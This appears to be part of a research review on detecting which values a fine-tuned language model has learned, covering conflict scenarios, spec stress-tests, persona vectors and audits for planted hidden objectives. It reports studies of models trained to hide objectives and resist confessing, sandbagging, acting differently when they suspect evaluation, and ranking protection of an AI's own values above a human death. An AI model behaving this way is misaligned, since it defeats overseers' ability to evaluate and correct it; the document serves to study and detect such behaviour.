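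1. List the rival values that fit the training data.
2. Write conflict scenarios for each pair of rivals, in several domains.
3. Before running the test, write down how often a model with each value would choose each action.
4. Run the scenarios on the trained model and on the same model before that training, and compare.

The first step is the hardest, because a test can't reveal a rival that nobody listed. One source of possible rivals is a general theory of human values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Pairing values from opposite sides gives 12 conflicts, such as power against universalism. The theory covers the main human motives, but the rival that matters in a particular dataset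 may be something like "give long answers", which no theory of human values includes.

Researchers who write down their predictions in advance can't fit an explanation to whatever result they get, which the persona accounts often allow. In the sales example, the company might predict that an honest assistant would recommend the cheaper product in 80% of the conflict scenarios and a revenue-seeking one in 20%. Even a model with a definite value will misread some situations, so the company wouldn't predict 100% and 0%.

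Comparing the assistant with the earlier model shows what the training contributed. If the assistant recommends the cheaper product 80% of the time, but already did so 78% of the time before training on the sales chats, it probably didn't learn this honest behaviour from them.

### How many scenarios a test needs

The odds formula from the Bayesian account also works for test answers. With predictions of 80% and 20%, an honest recommendation multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 4, and a dishonest one divides them by 4. If the first rival is true and predicts an action with probability $p$, while the other predicts it with probability $q$, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per scenario is

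$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Starting from even odds, it takes about $\ln(100)/D$ scenarios to reach expected odds of 100 to 1.

| Predictions of the two rivals | Average gain per scenario, $D$ | Scenarios needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 2.65 | 2 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.83 | 6 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.19 | 25 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.02 | 230 |
| Equal | 0 | No number is enough |

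These are averages. With six scenarios at 80% and 20%, the odds end up at 16 to 1 or lower about a third of the time, even if the assistant is honest. With 12 scenarios, they end up above 100 to 1 about 93% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. Twelve rewordings of one question about phone contracts are closer to one scenario than to twelve, because whatever makes the assistant misread one version will probably make it misread the others. The odds compare only the rivals on the list, so an assistant that always recommends the product the customer mentioned first could produce very high odds for honesty if that product was usually the cheaper one.

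### Generating scenarios automatically

ConflictScope is a pipeline that uses language models to write conflict scenarios and score the answers. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a scenario is a tuple $(d, A, v_1, v_2)$, where $d$ describes a situation and $A$ contains two possible actions. Each value is a function that picks one of the actions, and the two values must pick different ones:

$$v_1(d, A) \neq v_2(d, A)$$

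The scenarios are based on 66 values in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. These values form 2,145 pairs, of which 2,029 remained after pairs with too-similar descriptions were removed. Generating 20 scenarios for each remaining pair and filtering them for quality left 11,188 scenarios.

A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how far a tested model's action follows a given value. Averaging over every scenario that involves the value gives $a$ for the original model and $a'$ for the fine-tuned one. The reported score is the share of the possible change that took place:

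$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \;\text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \;\text{ otherwise}$$

If a model follows honesty in 60% of the scenarios before training and 80% after, it has closed half of the gap to 100%, and $G$ is 0.5. If it falls from 60% to 30%, $G$ is −0.5. Liu and colleagues designed this score to measure how training on one value affects the others. It works less well for telling which of two rival values a model learned, because it averages over conflicts with many different values. It therefore measures how strongly a model favours honesty in general, not whether the model learned honesty rather than revenue.

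For that question, only scenarios about that pair are relevant, and an average of only five or six per pair remained after filtering. According to the table above, that is barely enough to distinguish rivals that predict 80% and 20%, and far too few for rivals that predict 55% and 45%. The filter also removed the most similar values because it's hard to write conflicts between them. But similar values are especially likely to fit the same training data, so a developer may need to write those scenarios by hand.

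Liu and colleagues also tested models under pressure. They inserted an answer that violates the trained values into the conversation as if the model had already given it, added a generic follow-up message from the user, and checked whether the model went back to its values. A model that only continues the pattern in the conversation would fail this test even if it had answered the original question well.

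### Stress-testing the rules themselves

Conflict scenarios can also show where a developer's instructions leave the choice between values open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, used them to look for gaps in model specs. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a user request and two more versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios.

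Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude Opus 4 first described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then scored each model's answer against that range. Disagreement on a scenario is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever of the two values divides the models more. In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

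In a set of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models clearly disagreed in over 220,000, and the disagreement was widespread in more than 70,000. Models also differed consistently by company. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI's on efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok on emotional depth. These comparisons involve only finished models, so they can't show whether the differences come from the specs, the feedback or pretraining.

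Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreement among models trained on the same spec points to a flaw in the spec. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether answers from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with OpenAI's published spec.

| Scenarios | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

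If five very different answers all break the spec, perhaps no answer could satisfy it. Some of the scenarios look like this. For example, under the spec, the models should assume the user has good intentions and also avoid enabling harm. These two principles conflict when a user asks for risky information that has a plausible research use.

The figures are weaker evidence of contradictions than they seem. Among scenarios where at least one model fails, all five fail 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% of the time when disagreement is high. Most of the increase in unanimous failures may therefore come from failures being more common. The judges also agreed only about 70% of the time. In one case, a model helped a parent plan a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because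 leaving out established theories makes the curriculum inaccurate.

In other high-disagreement scenarios, the models' answers differ but all comply with the spec. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed them all. If the spec gives no basis for ranking these answers, feedback based on it won't favour one over another, and each model will keep the tendency it already had.

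In a shorter summary with the same title, Zhang and colleagues note that the list of values came from Claude's conversations and that Claude did most of the scoring, both of which could bias the comparison between companies.

### Four ethical outlooks from the same refusals

Two models can also act the same way for different reasons. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests based on four short constitutions. In the consequentialist constitution, whether an action is right depends on its results. In the deontological one, it depends on duties that hold whatever the results, and in the virtuous one, on good character and judgement. The subordinate constitution requires the model to leave the choice of goals to people.

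The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only to be helpful. For each constitution, a larger model criticised and rewrote this model's harmful answers until they fit the principles. All four versions refuse to explain how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The consequentialist version's reason is that this would damage trust in the team, and the deontological version's reason is that people have inviolable dignity. The training set combined 500 of these rewritten answers with 500 ordinary helpful ones.

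The broad condition used many kinds of harmful requests, while two narrow conditions used only requests about harassment or only requests about illegal activity. Del Pinal and colleagues then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The original model complied 92.1% of the time.

| Constitution | Harmful answers after broad training | After harassment only | After illegal activity only |
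|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Training on one kind of harm made every model much safer in general. Del Pinal and colleagues call this emergent alignment, the opposite of emergent misalignment. The models also became safer on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data. After training on harassment alone, the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers fell from 97.6% to between 31.9% and 44.3%.

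The safety ranking of the constitutions sometimes changed with the training data. The virtuous model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment. Training on illegal activity produced the same overall order as broad training. On misinformation, however, the virtuous, consequentialist and deontological models did about equally well after broad training, but after training on illegal activity the consequentialist model gave harmful answers 24.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the virtuous model and 15.2% for the deontological one. A developer who chose a constitution by testing it on familiar kinds of requests could choose the wrong one for unfamiliar kinds.

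#### What the models say they believe

HarmBench can't show which outlook a model learned, because all four outlooks recommend refusing its requests. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". About half the statements in each category express the opposite of the outlook, so a model couldn't score highly by agreeing with everything.

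| Model | Answers that fit a duty-based outlook | Answers that fit a utilitarian outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63% | 61% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13% | 82% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32% | 84% |
| Consequentialist, illegal activity only | 56% | 75% |
| Deontological, broad | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal activity only | 94% | 60% |

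These differences are evidence against the idea that refusals just bring out a generic good assistant. If refusals did only that, the constitutions should all have had about the same effect.

The other rows should be compared with the first. After broad training, the deontological model favoured duty no more than the original model did, and differed only in its rejection of utilitarian statements. The virtuous models gave answers that fit virtue ethics 90–95% of the time, but the original model already did so 93% of the time, so these scores don't show that the training succeeded. The broad subordinate model's agreement with deferring to authority fell from 56.7% to 33.3%, apparently because it hedged on so many statements. It openly disagreed with only 5% of them.

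All of this measures the models' statements rather than their choices. The training answers also state the theories explicitly. For instance, one deontological refusal includes the claim that the rightness of an action doesn't depend on whether it leads to good outcomes. A model that had learned to repeat such sentences would do well on the questionnaire whether or not it acted on them. A test of choices might have each model manage a charity's budget when breaking a promise to one donor would help many more people, and record how it uses the money.

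### Whether there is one value to find

The method described so far assumes that a model has one set of priorities, which a good enough test would reveal. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether those priorities stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models faced each choice on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

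In one experiment, the models chose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 10% and changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5%. A model whose choices survive rewording, a common check in this kind of research, may therefore still choose differently in a new task.

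In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, receiving money or stopping their own shutdown. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

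Trhlik and colleagues also report that the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another varies by a median factor of 2.47. This is the ratio of the largest of five estimates to the smallest, so random error alone would push it above 1. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

It's unclear whether the models' priorities changed or only their prediction of what the reader of a school essay or Reddit post expects. In either case, a test in one context can't show which value will guide the model in another. Answers to the question asked on its own, with no task around it, were often among the most unusual, so they aren't a neutral baseline.

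#### Several orderings in one model

A model's priorities may also vary when the task stays the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports asking seven open models the same questions many times. Some questions concerned the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

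Random slips around a single ranking shouldn't produce this. Suppose the model chooses A over B, and B over C, at least half the time each. If it has one ranking and its errors on different items are independent, then

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

where $p_{AC}$ is the probability of choosing A over C. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

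They then extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for several rankings. On each question, the model first picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then chooses according to that ranking's scores $\theta$, apart from a share $\alpha_k$ of choices that it makes at random:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) \right]$$

A mixture of rankings usually predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, with priority given to protecting children and pregnant women. Human choices split into a 59% component with similar priorities and a 26% component that favours protecting doctors and executives instead. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, but that number is doubtful because the method allows at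 most five and didn't recover five reliably in tests on artificial data.

The extra rankings aren't necessarily values, because a model can also give several rankings on a factual question. When asked which of two cities has more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors affecting several items at once could also make a model appear to have several rankings.

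A 60% rate of honest recommendations from the sales assistant is therefore ambiguous. The assistant might lean slightly towards honesty in every chat, or it might be completely honest in 60% of chats and purely commercial in the rest. Asking for several recommendations in each chat would help tell these apart, since in the second case the answers within a chat would agree with one another. However, models also tend to stay consistent with what they have just said, so the researchers would have to compare the result with separate chats.

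### Choosing a letter instead of an action

Many tests ask the model to answer A or B. Because models can favour one letter, researchers usually present each dilemma in both orders and average the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, point out that averaging makes a model that ignores the content look balanced. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed. It therefore chose each option in exactly 50% of trials, as an undecided model would.

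The study gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, and measured how decisive each model was on a scale from 0 (always 50–50) to 1 (always the same action). It also counted the dilemmas on which a model mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options, and repeated the test with different software and settings.

| Model and setting | Decisiveness | Dilemmas with the same letter in both orders |
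|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, subscription software | 0.34 | 61% |
| Opus 4.8, direct connection | 0.66 | 39% |
| Opus 4.8, direct connection with reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, limited output | 0.06 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 22% |

A model that chose at random would repeat its letter on about 34% of the dilemmas, so only the first and fourth rows show a clear preference for a letter. Opus's gain in decisiveness came entirely from changing the software, with no change in reasoning. Over the direct connection, Opus also refused to answer 10.3% of the time, sometimes because one letter would oversimplify the decision. The subscription software produced no refusals, so testing only through it would not have revealed them.

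Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model repeats its letter when the options are swapped, next to any measure of decisiveness. If that rate is high, we can't infer anything about the model's values from a result near 50%. A clear preference for one action is still informative, because a model that only follows the letter would choose each action half the time when the options appear equally often in each order.

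### Models that suspect a test

Models may also suspect that a scenario is a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that frontier models have become more aware of being evaluated as their general abilities have grown.

This adds a rival to every list of candidate values: "do what the evaluators want to see". It leads to the same behaviour as the intended value in every scenario the model recognises as a test, so by the earlier calculation no number of those scenarios can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires situations the model classifies as real, or pairs of scenarios that differ only in how much they look like tests.

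It is harder to measure whether a model acts on its suspicion of being tested than whether it has that suspicion. According to cheema, Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse.

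A model can behave worse because it suspects it is in a simulation. In the recreated cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation is weaker evidence of good values, because a model that only wanted to pass the test would behave well too.

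## Predicting from a model's internals which values will change

Conflict scenarios work only after a model has been trained, and a model that recognises them as tests may act differently elsewhere. Measurements of activations, weights or output probabilities might help with both problems. Before training, researchers could use them to forecast which concept a model will learn. Nadaf's comparison of first training steps was such a forecast, though the difference it found was small. After training, the measurements could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to write scenarios about.

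### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues built their conflict scenarios from Anthropic's constitution to study how training a model to follow one value changes how much it follows others. They used four pretrained models, OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion, and trained separate copies on individual values, using two methods. For DPO, they collected 4,000 preference pairs per value from public datasets, choosing pairs in which one answer clearly followed the value better. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 5,000 answers per value. Only 49 of the 66 values had enough public preference data, so for each combination of model and method, they trained on 49 values and tested on all 66.

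Each cell of the grid, $G(v_1, v_2)$, is the score from the previous section. It measures how much training on $v_1$ changed how often a model follows $v_2$, as a fraction of the possible change. An older version of the score divided falls by the difference between 1 and the starting rate, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 would have counted as −6 instead of −0.67, and a few such cells would have dominated the grid.

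Training on one value had large side effects on the others. In Qwen3 8B with DPO, $G$ averaged 0.33 for the trained value, and the other values changed by an average of 0.18, up or down.

The pattern of side effects was also much the same in all four models. The grids had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.93 between any two models trained with DPO, and 0.87 to 0.94 between any two trained with supervised fine-tuning. Between a DPO grid and a fine-tuning grid, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69. The training method and its accompanying data therefore mattered more than the choice of model. This is a little surprising given the differences between Llama and Gemma and between neighbouring checkpoints. But two models can start with different values and still have the same values rise and fall together, and Liu and colleagues tested only one checkpoint of each model.

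### Five predictors

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the grids without using the trained models. They represented each value as a list of numbers and measured how similar each pair of lists was. For all but the first method below, the pretrained model wrote answers supporting each value and answers opposing it.

| Predictor | How it represents a value |
|---|---|
| Description | A separate language model turns the value's definition into a list of numbers (an embedding) |
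| Example behaviour | The average difference between the embeddings of supporting and opposing answers |
| Weight difference | The difference in weights between a copy fine-tuned on the supporting answers and one fine-tuned on the opposing answers |
| Persona vector | The average difference in the model's activations between supporting and opposing answers |
| Gradient direction | The average direction in which DPO on these answers would push the activations |

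Similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the side effects, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. Embeddings of example behaviour did much better than descriptions, though not as well as activations, so descriptions do poorly partly because they lack examples.

A developer who chooses a set of values because their definitions sound compatible may therefore know almost nothing about how those values will interact in training. This conclusion applies only to embeddings, which often place a statement close to its opposite. A careful human reader or a strong language model might do better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test either.

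Even with activations, the best predictors reach a rank correlation of only 0.45, which accounts for about 20% of the variation in the ranks. No measure of similarity could account for all of it, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might change kindness more than training on kindness changes honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that a symmetric measure could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, which would account for 79% of the variation, roughly four times as much as the best predictors do.

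With more work, a developer could get a more accurate forecast by training a small model on each value, measuring the side effects, and expecting much the same pattern in a larger model. The DPO grid from the smaller OLMo model has a correlation of 0.92 with the grid from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. This forecast benefits from using the same training data, but that may not matter much, since persona vectors computed from the real DPO pairs predicted only slightly better than those computed from generic answers.

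Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model holds a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation an answer that violated those values. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values afterward, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions was not reliably related to how often models returned. The researchers deliberately chose sets across a wide range of similarity, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be among the sets developers consider.

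### Screening training data with a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The version that Liu and colleagues use takes four steps:

1. A language model writes instructions that call for a trait and instructions that call for its opposite.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both, and a judge removes answers that don't follow their instructions.
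3. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.
4. They add each layer's vector to the activations while the model answers new questions, and keep the layer where this changes the trait most.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vectors to screen training data. For each training prompt $x_i$, the developer compares the activations $h$ for the training answer $y_i$ with those for the answer $y_i'$ that the model would have given anyway:

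$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\big] \cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because training changes a model only where the data differ from what it already does. If a dataset of sales chats scores 2.1 for flattery and the model's own answers score 2.0, training on the dataset will probably have little effect on how much the model flatters. If they score 0.4 instead, the developer can expect more flattery after training, and can look for the chats with the largest differences.

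This method can catch only traits for which someone has computed a vector, and it may miss harm that comes from something else. For example, measurements of persona traits missed the harm from false facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues presented in two ways.

### Forecasting harm question by question

After narrow harmful training, a model usually gives harmful answers to some unrelated questions and not to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers. Before fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model, they recorded its activations for each test question and measured how far those activations extended along 150 random directions. They then used a linear regression on these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

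The predictions explained 22–52% of the variation between questions. According to the researchers' slides, the predictions' typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the error from guessing the average every time. Activations from the pretrained model worked as well as those from the instruction-trained one, so some of what makes a question vulnerable is already there after pretraining.

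To fit the regression, the researchers needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions. The method can then predict its scores on the rest, but it can't warn a developer that a dataset will cause harm before anyone trains on it. Which values change depends on the data as well as the earlier model, because different harmful datasets made the same model fail on different questions.

### A direction for being on the right track

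In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a more general signal. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the model's current approach is to succeed, not in the moral sense. If training raises this signal for whatever it rewards, the signal could help show what a model has learned to aim for.

Researchers wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Using the first paragraph written after the assistant has found the rule, they took Qwen3 8B's average activation after the point where the text satisfies the rule and subtracted its average activation before that point. The resulting direction predicts the model's confidence on other tasks. On competition mathematics, strengthening this direction made the model less likely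 to stop and correct itself, and weakening it made the model more likely to do so.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a different word from short lists. The favoured word had the highest value on its list 21% of the time before training, about what chance would give, and 36.2% of the time afterwards. In an unrelated coding task, the researchers asked 20 of these models to use their favoured word in variable names. The models wrote code with fewer comments, as they do when researchers strengthen the direction directly.

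Preference training leaves a trace of what it rewarded, but the trace is unreliable for finding an unknown preference, since the direction would have pointed to the wrong word on nearly two thirds of the lists.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test whether anyone can find an unknown objective after training by planting one and asking others to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population in brackets, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. In a later game, the planted behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports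 that the auditors in that game classified only one of five models correctly.

*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with a Claude agent so that researchers can repeat the test. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All were further trained not to confess. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

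The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped in a few cases, for example raising success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 for a model that quietly opposed AI regulation. But steering the models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then pursued.

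The agent's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group, models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% in the hardest group, models that learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. The lower figure is probably closer to what an auditor should expect for an unintended value, since developers mostly train on demonstrations and wouldn't write documents about a value they don't know they are teaching.

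Kocher and colleagues instead compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They run both on ordinary web text and record which next tokens fine-tuning has made more likely at each position. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher probability even in text about something else. A list of the tokens that rise most often can reveal the subject of the training data, even when two thirds of the data were unrelated. For a model with planted biases, the list contained words related to about a third of them. The method needs the original model, and it seems better suited to finding a topic than a motive. The sales assistant's list might contain words about prices whether the assistant had learned to be honest or to raise revenue.

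### Asking the model what it learned

A simpler way to audit a model is to ask it how it would behave. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Without such training, the results are poor. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pushback. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering.

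Learning a behaviour can even make a model worse at describing it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of its dishes raised compliance from 4% to 90%. But when asked to list its constraints, the model named an average of 0.16 out of five, down from 0.48 before fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment is a partial exception. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained on wrong trivia answers described themselves as more harmful, and that this effect faded after further training realigned them. The effect was weaker for models trained on insecure code. This agrees with the consistency study, in which such models chose the description of a safe system.

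#### Training models to report

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to report their own behaviour accurately. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Then they trained a single LoRA adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to models that weren't used in its training. With the adapter, a reconstruction of the 2025 model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model hadn't been trained to show but had picked up by generalizing. The model never stated the aim that connects the biases, which is to score well with reward models, so an auditor would have had a list of odd habits consistent with several motives.

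Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a new adapter for each model they audited, using that model's fine-tuning data. They compared it with the earlier adapter on seven planted behaviours and one control model without one. The earlier adapter was inconsistent. It always detected a model that inserts French phrases but never detected one that switches to French entirely, instead reporting behaviours that model did not have.

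In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) set the narrower task of reviewing a single answer for a named kind of problem. They add an adapter to the model, keep it off while the model answers, and then switch it on for the review.

| Method | Successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agent with conversation only | 35.5% of audits | Unknown, since every model had something to find |
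| Claude agent with the best tool in *AuditBench* | 58.0% of audits | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Claude agent with an introspection adapter | 59% of audits | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Introspection adapter on sandbagging models | 33.0% of answers mention sandbagging | 15.8% of answers from models that don't sandbag |
| Introspection adapter, in Kutsyk and Zieliński's test | A correct report for 39% of questions | 59% of answers describe an invented behaviour |
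| Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter | A correct report for 66% of questions | 29% of answers describe an invented behaviour |
| Dietz and colleagues' reviewer | 96.6% of biased answers flagged | 4.7% of clean answers flagged |

False alarms can make a flag weak evidence of a problem. In the sandbagging test, an answer that mentions sandbagging only about doubles the odds that the model sandbags. Even in the last row, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the problem is. Dietz and colleagues used equal numbers of biased and clean answers. If one answer in a hundred were biased, then out of 10,000 answers the reviewer would flag about 97 of the 100 biased ones and about 465 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

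Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked whether their adapter merely summarises the training data. They applied it to five checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run that taught a model to switch to French after a secret trigger. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report when the model had learned the habit only slightly or not at all, but more than half did once it had learned most of it. The training data were the same throughout, so the reports depend on what the model has learned.

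### Why a readable direction need not drive behaviour

Many of these methods start from a direction in the activations that corresponds to a value. Finding such a direction doesn't show that the value determines what the model does, since a finished chat model can contain an accurate direction for evil without being evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that post-training mostly changes how active such directions are rather than replacing them, and that most of the suppression happens at the DPO stage.

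A direction can also affect one kind of output and not another. Kutsyk and Zieliński expect fine-tuning to leave a direction for the learned behaviour, but see no reason for it to influence what the model says about itself, which they expect to reflect its long practice at calling itself helpful and harmless. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that raising the value signal on one word in the user's list didn't make the model pick that word more often, although the same signal strongly affected how confidently the model worked.

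The examples used to compute a direction may also be underspecified. Suppose the answers that support honesty are also longer than those that oppose it. If the model represents honesty and length as perpendicular directions of equal strength, the persona vector points halfway between them. An answer that is only longer would then have the same cosine similarity with the "honesty" vector, 0.71, as one that is only more honest. Steering wouldn't reveal the mistake, because adding the vector makes the model's answers both more honest and longer.

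Removing a direction is a stronger test than reading it, but the direction has to come from the right model. When Li and colleagues tried to repair their medical model, suppressing its own direction helped, but suppressing the one from the insecure-code model did not. For the sales assistant, the company could use answers matched for length and tone to compute one vector for honesty and another for raising revenue. It could then remove each in turn while the assistant chooses between a cheap product that suits the customer and an expensive one that doesn't. If removing the revenue vector changed the recommendations and removing the honesty vector did not, that would be fairly good evidence of which value the assistant had been following in those chats.
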